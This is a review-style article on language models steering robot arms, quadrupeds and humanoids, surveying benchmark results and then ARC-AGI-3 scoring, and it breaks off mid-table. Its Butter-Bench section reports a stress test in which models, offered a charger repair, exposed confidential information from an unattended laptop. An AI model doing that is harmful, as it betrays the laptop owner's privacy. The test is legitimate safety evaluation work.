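An arm fixed to a table can stop without falling over, so Berman and colleagues did not pause the simulator while it waited. They ran 40 kitchen tasks from LIBERO, such as putting a plate on the stove, five times each. Under direct control, the model gives seven numbers that move and turn the hand and open or close the gripper. It does not have to work out the force on each joint, as it does when it controls the legs directly. After every movement, it receives camera images and readings from force sensors in the gripper, but never the objects' coordinates.

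Mythos Preview had the highest success rate, with 11 successes in 200 trials (5.5%), and the lowest rate was 0. The model has to identify the plate, bring the hand to it, line up the gripper, hold on while moving and let go in the right place. Failure at any of these stages can ruin the task.

Opus 4.6 was much better than Opus 4 and 4.1 at reaching, touching and grasping the right object. It touched and grasped objects more often than Mythos Preview did, but completed fewer tasks because it made more mistakes and adjustments.

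GPT-6 Astra has since solved most of the harder LIBERO-PRO cases with plain camera images in the Robo-Harness K1 experiments, so 5.5% is no longer a good guide to what a language model can do with a robot arm.

### When a supervisor makes a policy worse

Berman and colleagues then paired each language model with MolmoAct, a VLA that proposes the arm's next movement. The language model could accept the proposal, change it or replace it. Every model succeeded far more often this way than when it controlled the arm directly. But on the 40 standard tasks, every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone.

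Simple arithmetic helps to explain how a capable supervisor can do harm. Let p be the probability that the policy's proposal would work. The supervisor overrides a good proposal with probability f and a bad one with probability h, and its own replacement works with probability q. The probability that the step succeeds is then

p(1 − f) + p × f × q + (1 − p) × h × q

The policy alone succeeds with probability p, so supervision helps only if

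(1 − p) × h × q > p × f × (1 − q)

The left side is the gain from replacing bad proposals, and the right side is the loss from replacing good ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of proposals are good, the supervisor catches 60% of the bad ones, and its replacements work 30% of the time. It then has to leave good proposals alone more than 97% of the time to break even. If it overrides one good proposal in ten, the success rate falls from 90% to 85.5%.

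If the policy always fails (p = 0), replacing it cannot lower the success rate, and any replacement that works raises it. Berman and colleagues tested this case with three new tasks in familiar scenes, none of which MolmoAct could complete. In 36 trials per model, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 had some success, but only Mythos Preview solved a significant portion.

Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on the standard tasks because it overrode MolmoAct too often, but the same tendency may have helped it on the new tasks. An ideal supervisor would intervene more often when the policy is less reliable. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed some of this judgement, following MolmoAct very often on the standard tasks and much less on the new ones. Opus 4 and 4.1 followed it at roughly the same rate on both, which suggests that they could not tell when its suggestions were good.

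A model counts as following the trained policy only if it passes on all seven numbers exactly, so a tiny adjustment is as much a deviation as a completely different movement. A low rate of following doesn't necessarily mean that the model rejected the overall plan.

The new tasks also favour supervision. Berman and colleagues chose ones that MolmoAct always failed, so a single success was enough to beat it. A household robot would face a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar tasks, with no labels to tell them apart. Whether a supervisor is worth having would depend on that mixture, because on the standard tasks these models still did more harm than good.

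Giving a model more ready-made movements doesn't always help. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a small test of GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot. The model succeeded 90% of the time on a harder task when it chose movements from camera images, but only 25% of the time on a simpler task when it selected preset motions from text descriptions.

### Steering a robot that can already walk

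A policy keeps the quadruped on its feet, and the language model decides where it goes. The model sets the forward, sideways and turning speeds and regularly receives a picture from the front camera. Berman and colleagues tested this setup on eleven tasks.

| Task | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Find the X | Walk to a table about 25 feet away, marked with a large blue X |
| Visual search | Find a red sphere hidden in a walled arena |
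| Colour sequence | Visit coloured circles in a given order |
| Return home | Follow markers to a goal, then find the way back once they have vanished |
| Maze | Get through a maze using only the front camera |
| Invisible walls | Reach a visible goal when unseen walls block the direct route |
| Obstacle course | Get past walls with gaps of different widths |
| One-shot course | Plan all the commands from a map, then walk without a camera |
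| Drift detection | Patrol four points while the software distorts the commands |
| Turn correction | Notice that a turn fell short and complete it |
| Explore and report | Look around an arena, then answer questions about its layout |

The best score was 54 out of 100, by Mythos Preview at its highest reasoning setting. Some tasks give credit for partial progress, so the score isn't the percentage of tasks completed. Models could do simple navigation but reliably failed when they had to keep track of their position for a long time or plan a whole route in advance.

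More reasoning made little difference to most models' scores. Opus 4.6 scored between 37.8 and 40.4 whether it used no reasoning, a fixed reasoning budget or the highest setting. The exception was Mythos Preview, whose score rose from 40.2 at a low setting to 54.1 at the highest.

Results for individual tasks are less certain. Opus 4.7 scored 3% on invisible walls, compared with 15% for Opus 4.6, but scored 24 points higher on correcting turns. Berman and colleagues suggest that the newer model was better at correcting itself but worse at replanning around hidden obstacles. Each model had 100 trials per condition. If those were divided among the eleven tasks, each task had only about nine trials, too few to put much weight on such differences.

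*HumanCLAW* (2026) found a similar weakness in a simulated humanoid. A vision-language model chose short skill commands, and separate software turned each one into less than a second of full-body movement. Over 1,218 episodes in 41 indoor scenes, the agent had to find an object, walk to it and interact with it. Even with balance and motor errors removed from the test, the best of nine models succeeded only 16.8% of the time. The models often lost track of where the body was, whether it had reached the goal and whether it had hit something.

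Models generally struggled at first with the easy version of the one-shot course, an L-shaped hallway, because they had to turn distances on a map into commands without seeing the result. Every model improved after a few practice runs on the same course, and Mythos Preview did well after one. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed any trials, even after twenty practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models were learning a particular sequence rather than a general way of planning routes.

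The models also made little use of older experience within an episode. In some arm trials, the software kept only the first ten turns and the most recent six or twelve. Only Opus 4.6 became significantly worse, and some weaker models improved, perhaps because the dropped turns had confused them. Without the opening turn, though, models forgot basic conventions and started to repeat themselves.

### A distance in words, a heading in degrees

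To find out what the models were missing, Berman and colleagues gave them extra information. The most useful aid for the arm was a cursor, a small red X that the model could move around the gripper camera's image. On request, the software reported which object was under the X and how far away it was. On ten of the kitchen tasks, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's success from 3 to 16 of 50 trials (6% to 32%), and the other models also improved a lot.

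Neither depth maps, which show distance as colours, nor labelled outlines of the objects made much difference. A depth map includes the distances that the cursor can report, so lack of data can't be the whole problem. The models probably struggled to read an exact distance from a colour, whereas the cursor gave them a number for the point they selected. The measuring tools in Robo-Harness K1 have the same advantage.

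For the quadruped, the most consistent aid was a compass showing the robot's heading in degrees, which improved every model's score at every reasoning setting tested. A green crosshair in the centre of the picture had little effect, and a depth overlay slightly lowered the stronger models' scores.

Replacing the front camera with one behind and above the robot lowered Opus 4.6's score by 3.6 points but raised Opus 4.7's by 5.8 and Mythos Preview's by 10.7. The change helped most where the robot had to track its own position over time. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models mainly needed better orientation, not a different view. That fits the compass result well, but Mythos Preview evidently benefited from a different view too.

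Newer models were also better at reading ordinary images. When Berman and colleagues replaced the pictures with descriptions written by Gemini 3.1, older Claude models improved, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. LiveCraft later showed a similar pattern in Minecraft, where screenshots helped only the strongest model.

### Mistakes on the real quadruped

Berman and colleagues also let models steer a real Go2 around an office. They ran too few trials to calculate useful success rates, but the failures resemble those in simulation and are easier to understand.

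In one test, the robot started facing away from an overturned table marked with a blue X, about 25 feet away, and had to get within a metre of it. Models turned the robot until the table came into view and then walked it towards the table. The most common failure was stopping too soon. Older models sometimes missed the table altogether and wrote that they were getting closer while the robot was moving away. Grok 4.1 Fast responded to the table's reflection in a glass door by sending the robot rushing at the door, until someone stopped it.

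The crosshair helped Opus 4.6 walk the robot straight down a hallway. When the hallway drifted to the left of the mark, the model concluded that the robot was facing too far right and corrected its heading. But the model also used the crosshair, which shows only direction, to judge whether the robot's body would clear an obstacle. It reasoned that a small trash can left of the mark was out of the way, although the can was directly in front of the robot. The robot walked into the can, caught a leg on it and dragged the can for a couple of metres.

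No model, with any harness, completed a loop of the office corridors using vision alone. Some missed the opening to the next corridor. Others acted as if they had already turned into it, turned again and walked the wrong way. One such error could ruin the run because the model then interpreted every new picture based on a mistaken position.

Opus 4.7 did much better with the same type of robot when it could write software for it. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, reports that in May 2026 the model completed all but one of the tasks in Anthropic's Project Fetch experiment in 9 minutes and 35 seconds. Opus 4.1 could not do any of them in August 2025. Opus 4.7 still had difficulty moving a beach ball precisely, and Anthropic notes that none of the tasks required low-level control of the legs.

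Locating the robot can remain the weak point even when a newer model writes the software. In Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, Claude Fable 5 had to make a drone find a person in an office and follow them. On the real drone, its software detected and followed people better than the reference software, which people had written with coding agents. But its three-dimensional model of the office was wrong, and it flew the drone towards a wall that it mistook for a doorway.

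### Butter-Bench: the language model's part alone

In Embody, a poor result can come from the model's decisions, its understanding of the scene or its control of the body. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) removes most of the control problem by using a robot so simple that it doesn't need a VLA. The robot is a small wheeled base with a tray, a camera and a laser scanner, and its own software makes maps, plans paths and avoids obstacles. The language model calls one tool at a time, for example to drive a set distance, take a photo, go to a point on the map, send a message or wait.

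Sharrock and colleagues divided the job of delivering butter in an office into five smaller tasks and added the full delivery as a sixth. Each model attempted each task five times. Three people did the same tasks through a web interface with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
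|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the exit and find the packages | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Work out which package has the butter | 40 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Notice that the recipient is not at their desk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait until the recipient confirms the pick-up | 20 | 20 | 20 | 67 |
| Reach the kitchen in moves of at most 4 metres | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Make the full delivery and return to the charger | 40 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
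| Average | 40 | 37 | 30 | 95 |

The other three models scored lower, with Gemini ER 1.5 (a version of Gemini trained to reason about robots) at 27%, Grok 4 at 23% and Llama 4 Maverick at 7%. The gap between the models and people is far too large to be due to chance. The order of the best models is less certain, since Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts and Claude in 11.

Sharrock and colleagues conclude that the robot training did not improve Gemini ER 1.5's score. Gemini ER 1.5 had 8 successes and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 12, a difference that could easily be chance. They also don't know which version of Gemini 2.5 the robot model came from, so comparing it with Pro doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

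Some individual scores are misleading. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's 60% score for reaching the kitchen to luck rather than good route planning. Models repeatedly chose points on a straight line to the target and ignored the walls. After several failed attempts, the robot sometimes drifted around the corner and got close enough to the kitchen to finish.

Claude scored zero for identifying the butter partly because it was cautious. In one attempt, it correctly suspected the paper bag and was right to want a closer look, but it turned the robot 45 degrees to the right, then 90 degrees to the left twice, lost sight of the packages and gave up. GPT-5 was also right to look closer, and it drove forward a little, read the label about chilling perishables and answered.

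To pass the waiting task, the robot had to wait until someone took the butter, which the instructions did not state. The request was to deliver the butter and then go back to charge, and the general instructions were to ask questions only when necessary. Grok 4 sent the robot back to its dock six seconds after announcing its arrival, before anyone had taken the butter off the tray. This followed the wording of the request but defeated its purpose. One of the three people also failed this task, so it was probably harder to interpret than the others.

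The full delivery doesn't combine all the skills, although Sharrock and colleagues describe it that way. To succeed, a model must go to the kitchen, get both handovers confirmed and dock, but it doesn't have to identify a package or find someone who has moved. Four models completed it 40% of the time even though they never noticed an absent recipient in the separate test.

The early trials also revealed safety problems. Models drove the wheeled robot down stairs until the instructions specified what kind of robot it was. Even then, a model that approached the stairs to photograph them as a warning could misjudge the distance and drive over the edge. Sharrock and colleagues point out that for a more complex robot, nobody could list every such limitation in advance.

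They also tested models when the robot's battery was low and its charger seemed broken. They offered to fix the charger in return for confidential information from an unattended laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen, possibly without recognising what it showed. GPT-5 declined to share the text but described where the open laptop was. Poor vision and poor judgement can therefore cause similar breaches but need different remedies.

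These models are even older than those in Embody, and newer ones don't seem to have published Butter-Bench scores. Andon Labs, which created the benchmark, has tested newer models on a related skill in *Blueprint-Bench 2*, where agents draw an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs. Gemini 4 Carbon matches the human score of 0.586, on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect plan scores 1. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, all used in Embody, rank between 22nd and 25th of 34 models.

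That is a large improvement in working out a layout from pictures, but the photographs are supplied and the agent doesn't have to keep track of a moving body. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) had five recent Claude models steer a simulated robot through everyday situations designed to provoke failures. The models still often misunderstood their surroundings.

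## Language models that write their own robot control code

Claude Opus 4.7 did much better with a robot dog once it could write software for the robot, and in September 2026 many robotics researchers began using language models in a similar way. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The following week, according to *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026), an OpenAI employee gave the model a cheap robot arm, some paintbrushes and a reference picture, and after five attempts it produced a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. Astra also briefly led RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of models built specifically for robots.

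Typically, a coding agent looks at a camera image, writes a short program that moves the arm, runs it, then looks at the new image and revises the program. Voyager works similarly in Minecraft, but its programs call ready-made commands such as "craft", whereas a robot program usually has to specify where in space the hand should go. Some harnesses instead let the model send each hand position through a tool, without writing a program. In both versions, ordinary software usually converts the position into joint angles, and the model needs no training on that robot first.

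### From a hand position to joint angles

This conversion, *inverse kinematics*, is old and well understood. Take an arm that moves in one plane, with an upper arm of length L₁ and a forearm of length L₂. To put the hand at a point x across and y up from the shoulder, the software calculates

cos(elbow) = (x² + y² − L₁² − L₂²) ÷ (2 × L₁ × L₂)

shoulder = atan2(y, x) − atan2(L₂ × sin(elbow), L₁ + L₂ × cos(elbow))

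where atan2(b, a) is the direction, as an angle, of a point a across and b up. If both parts of the arm are 30 cm long and the target is 30 cm across and 30 cm up, the elbow angle is 90° and the shoulder angle is 45° − 45° = 0°. The upper arm lies flat and the forearm points straight up. Bending the elbow the other way also works, with the upper arm vertical and the forearm flat. A target 70 cm away has no solution, so the software has to reject it or move the hand as close as it can.

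Real arms have more joints and usually more solutions, but the work is divided the same way. The model doesn't have to calculate joint angles, but it does have to supply the object's location, the side to grasp it from and how hard to push, because inverse kinematics doesn't determine these.

A program can also contain its own loop of looking and moving. For example, it might measure the distance between the gripper and a button in the image, move a fraction of that distance and measure again, without waiting for the language model each time. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026), Astra was asked to press an elevator button and wrote a short visual-feedback program of this kind without being told to.

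The same experiments measured how much prior knowledge helps. In 30 simulated trials, a full description of the robot's geometry and cameras cut the average completion time by 57.4%. Records of earlier successes, with matching images and movements, cut it by 68.6% even without the description. Experience from the simulator also halved the completion time on the real robot. These results come from one task, mostly from a fixed starting position, so the savings may be smaller where the robot has to find a different object each time.

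### AA-Robotics-Sim: practice, notes and a new room

After testing models on a physical robot arm in October 2026 (AA-Robotics v0.1), Artificial Analysis turned this kind of learning into a benchmark in November. AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1 gives coding agents control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with three-fingered hands and a head camera.

For each task, a model plays five practice episodes in a row, each in a new scene. The software then deletes everything except the files the model has written, which may contain notes, code or both. Ten scored episodes follow, with different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details. Each starts from a fresh copy of those files, so the model can't carry what it learns from one scored episode to the next.

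| Task | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Toy piano | The last key presses match the given melody |
| Chess | The board shows Black's checkmate in one move, and the hand is open |
| Abacus | The beads show the correct sum |
| Box to shelf | The box rests on the right shelf |
| Dishwasher | The dish rests in the rack |
| Laundry | Every piece is in the washing machine's drum |
| Conveyor | The part sits fully in place on a cart that the conveyor brings |
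| Pour-over | At least 150 ml goes through the coffee dripper, with at most 5% spilled |
| Water plants | Every pot gets at least 60 ml, with at most 20% spilled |
| Navigation | The robot reaches the goal without moving a package |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. With partial credit, their scores were 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7 out of 100. Astra's 39 failed episodes therefore earned about 26 points each on average, so Astra typically completed part of the task even when it failed.

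Success varied enormously between tasks, so Astra's overall success rate of 61% is a poor prediction for any particular one. All nine models reached the goal in every navigation episode, and Astra was also perfect on the piano, the abacus and the conveyor. These four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. The nine models together put only five dishes in the rack in 90 episodes, and none got a single item of laundry into the drum. That leaves Astra with 16 to 21 successes in 40 episodes of chess, shelving, pouring and watering.

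All ten scored episodes of a task also depend on the same practice session. If a model finds a good grip by chance while practising, it will use that grip in all ten, and if it writes down a wrong measurement, it may fail all ten. The difference between Fable and Sol is therefore far too small to rank them, and even Astra's lead would be more certain if each model had practised several times from scratch.

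*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found a similar split on another benchmark of the same humanoid. The older GPT-6 Astra received a camera image, the robot's joint readings, software for calculating arm positions and tools for running code, but no object positions. It succeeded in 110 of 150 episodes on five tasks, such as bending to pick something up. On a sixth task, PickBetweenTables, it failed all 17 reported episodes.

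### Who keeps the humanoid upright

The perfect navigation results seem to conflict with July's Embody tests, in which no model could get the same type of robot to stand up from the floor. Newer models are better, but the difference in the underlying software probably matters more.

Other projects with the G1 leave balance to existing controllers. In *EmbodiedBrain* (2026), GPT-6 Astra marks a destination on an overhead map. A route-finding program plots a path, and a path follower sends walking speeds to Unitree's locomotion software, which moves the legs. *ATLAS* (2026) uses Claude Opus 5.5 as its agent and runs a trained whole-body controller on the robot.

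AA-Robotics-Sim most likely also provides a shared walking controller, although Artificial Analysis describes the models as "directly controlling" the humanoid. All nine models walked perfectly, including some that could do little else with the robot. If each had been required to write its own walking controller in five practice episodes, at least some should have fallen over. If the controller was provided, the navigation score is evidence that models can choose a safe route, and it doesn't contradict July's finding that they needed a trained policy to handle a humanoid's legs.

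Speed remains a barrier to removing that layer. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes an attempt to have GPT-6 Astra take direct control of a walking four-legged robot at 50 commands a second. The run lasted five seconds because the model was too slow.

### A block in a bowl and a piece in a puzzle

Robot arms tolerate more error, but precise fitting was still difficult in early trials by Robocurve, a group that tests robot models. Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to 机器之心. With so few attempts, the true success rates could be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100% for the bowl and from about 1% to 32% for the puzzle, but the bowl task was clearly easier.

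Fitting a puzzle piece into its slot requires lining it up within a small margin, whereas an object placed in a bowl can be off by several centimetres. Once the piece touches the edge of the slot, the arm also has to respond to forces that a camera shows poorly. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in its case studies. Astra pushed a round block into a matching hole but could not line up a phone with its charger or plug in a network cable. When it dropped a coin flat on a box lid instead of into the slot, it couldn't pick the coin up again.

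Hands with many joints were even harder to control. Huang and colleagues had Astra control 20 finger joints per hand to stack bowls, but it never achieved a stable grasp, even after they gave it the exact positions of its fingers and palms.

Performance is improving quickly, though. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), another Chinese report, covers Ember-0, a test by the robotics company XDOF in which real two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6%, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, an improvement far too large to be chance over about 480 attempts. The newer model also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt. No earlier model had unfolded the shirt in 143 valid attempts.

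### RoboColiseum: strong on instructions, weak with objects

RoboColiseum gives language models and trained robot policies the same simulated tests, which allows a closer comparison between them. Huang and colleagues connected four language models to it through a harness called Agent2Act. Each model proposes several possible hand movements and predicts what will be visible afterwards. The software carries out the highest-ranked movement that the arm can make, or reports why it rejected them all. The model then receives new images and a record of how the actual movement differed from the requested one.

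The table shows scores from 0 to 100. The overall score is the unweighted average of the four tracks. Each track gives partial credit for steps within a task.

| System | Type | Overall | Instructions | Spatial reasoning | Manipulation | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paimon | Trained policy | 77.5 | 89.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 86.5 |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied | Trained policy | 76.9 | 89.1 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 79.8 |
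| Claude Opus 5.5 | Language model | 76.3 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 46.7 | 79.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Language model | 76.0 | 99.4 | 78.3 | 45.9 | 80.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Language model | 70.9 | 95.5 | 77.7 | 40.0 | 70.4 |
| DM0.5 | Trained policy | 70.8 | 84.4 | 61.5 | 63.7 | 73.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Language model | 66.9 | 85.9 | 69.4 | 38.8 | 73.4 |
| GigaBrain-0.7 | Trained policy | 65.0 | 81.7 | 47.3 | 63.2 | 68.0 |

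Despite the near-tie at the top, the best language model scores more than 16 points below the weakest listed policy in manipulation, which includes opening doors, pouring and clearing a desk. No language model scored above 20 on clearing the desk or above 7 on continuous sorting. The language models do very well at picking up the right object and understanding phrases such as "left of" and "second largest".

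Huang and colleagues attribute most of the manipulation failures to a limited understanding of how to handle objects. When they told Astra how to hold a pot, it switched to a better two-handed grip on the handles. The main tests included no such advice. The trained policies kept their own training and settings, so the comparison shows how finished systems perform rather than how much either type could learn from the same data.

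The robustness track repeats the instruction tasks under altered conditions. Blurred, blocked or missing camera images cut Sol's score from 96 to 18 but Opus's only from 97 to 76. More surprisingly for language models, rewording the request without changing its meaning lowered the four scores by 9 to 18 points.

*RoboColiseum* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared scores in simulation and on real robots for 22 combinations of robot and task, and found a correlation of 0.97. This is good evidence that tasks that are harder in the simulator are also harder in reality. But the correlation would be the same if every simulated score were 20 points too high, so it doesn't justify expecting a real robot to match a simulated score of 76.

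### What the harness contributes

Huang and colleagues also removed parts of the harness, using Astra on ten of the instruction tasks.

| Set-up | Tasks completed | Average decisions | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full harness | 9 of 10 | 16.7 | 32.5 |
| No report of how movements missed their targets | 8 of 10 | 35.6 | 58.3 |
| No gripper measurements or contact advice | 7 of 10 | 51.6 | 68.3 |
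| No check of where a movement lands in the image | 8 of 10 | 43.7 | 41.4 |
| Approximate movements allowed | 10 of 10 | 46.9 | 48.3 |
| Model sets joint angles itself | 8 of 10 | about the same | 19.6 |

Each task ran once per set-up, so one or two extra failures could be due to chance. A more informative difference is that Astra made more than twice as many decisions without the report on missed movements, because it had more trouble telling whether an action had worked.

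Removing the history seems to do more damage. On four layouts of a task that involves putting a block in a box, Astra succeeded every time with its record of past actions and twice without it. In both failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same attempts to place it. Four layouts are very few, and one of the two successes without the record was faster. Still, the repetition is what one would expect from a model that can't see what it has already tried, and Robo-Harness K1 produced similar behavior with a short record.

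In the last row, Astra did nearly as well when it set the joint angles itself, and it finished 40% sooner. So a model this capable can do simple picking without inverse kinematics, although the harness still calculated where given joint angles would put the hand.

### Will general models replace trained policies?

Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model could plausibly handle both reasoning and movement. Rankings now give this view some support. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), language models hold the top two places in an index that combines many robot benchmarks. The survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) finds that general models with a good harness match or beat trained policies on several simulated benchmarks, particularly on tasks where memory or an understanding of meaning helps. Language models have much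 more room to improve on broader tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 19.0% on RobotWorld, which included 63 tasks that none of the five models solved.

Some favourable results come from comparing the models with weaker alternatives. On Toropov's two-armed robot, Astra succeeded 90% of the time from camera images, compared with 30% for a conventional control program, but this is little evidence of how it would compare with a good trained policy.

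Physical Intelligence, the company behind the policy π0.5, takes the opposing view. It compares explaining a physical skill to a machine in a programming language to explaining the violin to a beginner, because the instructions are only a starting point and the student still has to practise. The company can cite results on 15 household challenges that the roboticist Benjie Holson set for humanoid robots, including buttoning a shirt and opening a door with a key. Holson expected the challenges to take years, but according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months.

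Epoch AI notes that most robot demonstrations involve systems tuned to specific tasks in specific settings, and warns against assuming that the skills transfer. A coding agent, by contrast, can start on an unfamiliar task from a written request, which is an advantage in home kitchens, since no two are alike.

Coding agents also practise, as AA-Robotics-Sim and the elevator experiments show. They store what they learn as notes and programs, whereas a trained policy stores it in network weights. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much physical skill can be written down as notes and code. An agent can easily record which side of a mug to grasp, but it may not be able to record how a plug feels as it slides into a socket. The failures with puzzle pieces, cables and laundry mostly involve this second kind of skill. However, Ember-0's work with knots and T-shirts suggests that the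 present boundary may move.

Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, gave Williams more practical objections: Astra is slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on a robot, which would need a smaller model whenever its internet connection failed. Epoch AI estimates that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people. If a person needs five seconds to pick up a named block, a typical robot would need 15 to 50. Astra averaged 32.5 minutes in RoboColiseum, nearly 400 times as long as that person, though the simulator may account for part of that time.

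Cost is a related problem. Galbot's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that Astra used 1.132 billion tokens, or about 23 million per episode, when it controlled the robot directly in 50 RoboDojo episodes. Toropov paid about $5 per episode.

The speed objection may weaken with time. Williams points out that the largest version of RT-2, one of the first VLAs, ran on four chips outside the robot and issued only one to three commands a second. Trained policies have become much faster since then, and general models could too.

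In the near term, general models look more likely to work with trained policies than to replace them. Galbot had Astra correct the target or prepare the contact before π0.5 took over. This combination succeeded in 48% of the episodes and used 45% fewer tokens than direct control. Williams expects general models to be useful to roboticists right away for building simulations and generating training data. 机器之心 describes a case where Astra used recordings of a real robot to reconstruct the scene in a physics simulator, including the camera positions and physical properties. If that works widely, general models will make trained policies cheaper to produce.

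## What the scores say about an agent's intelligence

GPT-6 Astra became known in robotics for a painting and a series of benchmark results, and its successor now leads an index of robot tests. Such scores measure how well an agent did on particular tasks. Whether they are also evidence of the agent's intelligence depends on what intelligence is. Benchmark designers have worked from two accounts of it, one based on success in many different environments and the other on learning new skills from little experience.

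### Broad success or efficient learning

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave the first account its best-known form. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and write the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate, with rewards kept within a fixed limit. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces μ. Simpler environments count for more, and an environment whose program is 10 bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. Nobody can calculate the sum, because no method finds K for every environment.

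*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) sketches a practical alternative to testing an agent in every possible environment. The test would limit the agent's time and use a sample of games drawn from a formal language for writing game rules. On this view, a good benchmark has a large and varied set of games, preferably generated rather than picked by hand, and scores agents by their average success. BALROG, with six games, follows the idea loosely.

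In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to measuring intelligence by skill at a known task. With enough training data or hand-written rules, developers can reach almost any level at chess with a program that could never learn anything else. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. A benchmark built on this definition needs unfamiliar tasks, kept secret from developers, and a clear statement of the knowledge they assume. It should also measure how much experience the agent needs to succeed.

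Both accounts favor agents that learn fast. Legg and Hutter's does so because an agent that faces every possible environment can't know them all in advance and has to learn. The accounts differ on a finite benchmark that a company can prepare for. If a lab trains its model on thousands of hours of Minecraft and the Minecraft score goes up, the agent now succeeds in one more environment, which counts toward its intelligence on Legg and Hutter's account. On Chollet's account, the agent has gained a skill but may be no more intelligent than before.

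### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, whose benchmarks are meant to put his definition of intelligence into practice. The first two used static puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third, a set of 135 small video games, of which 25 are public and for demonstration and 110 are private and for testing.

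The agent sees a grid of 64 × 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. The agent is told in the prompt that it is playing a game and should win, but not what winning means or what the keys do. It has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan a way to reach it. The game waits for each move, so speed doesn't matter.

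The designers wanted knowledge from outside the game to be of little use. The games contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". They rely on ideas that nearly everybody has, such as that objects persist when covered, or that things fall. To check that two games were different, the designers asked whether a single program that solved both could be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries, though they tolerated some lucky wins on the opening level, which serves as a tutorial.

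Finally, about ten members of the public tried each game for the first time, without instructions. A game stayed in the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it.

### How actions become a score

For each level the agent completes, the software compares the number of actions it took, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = (h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people did. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. The software stops a run at five times the baseline, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions.

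A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so later levels count for more. It can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight, so fast play early on can't make up for an unfinished game. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Take a game with six levels and a baseline of 20 actions on each. An agent uses 20 actions on each of the first three levels, 40 on the fourth and 25 on the fifth, and never finishes the sixth. Its level scores are 1, 1, 1, 0.25, 0.64 and 0, which gives

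(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.64 + 0) ÷ 21 = 10.2 ÷ 21, or about 49%

A plain count of completed levels would have given it 83%. (The equation printed in the paper squares the cap as well, which would allow 1.32 for a level. The paper's own text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both put the maximum at 1.15.)

Two very different agents can get the same total. An agent could score 63% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching people in 63% of the games and scoring zero in the others. Using 7% fewer actions than the baseline is enough to reach the cap, so the score also can't show differences between agents that are more efficient than that.

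### GPT-6 Astra's two results

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best general model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra nearly completed it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for 55 of the private games in two harnesses, at six settings for how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
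|---|---|---|---|---|
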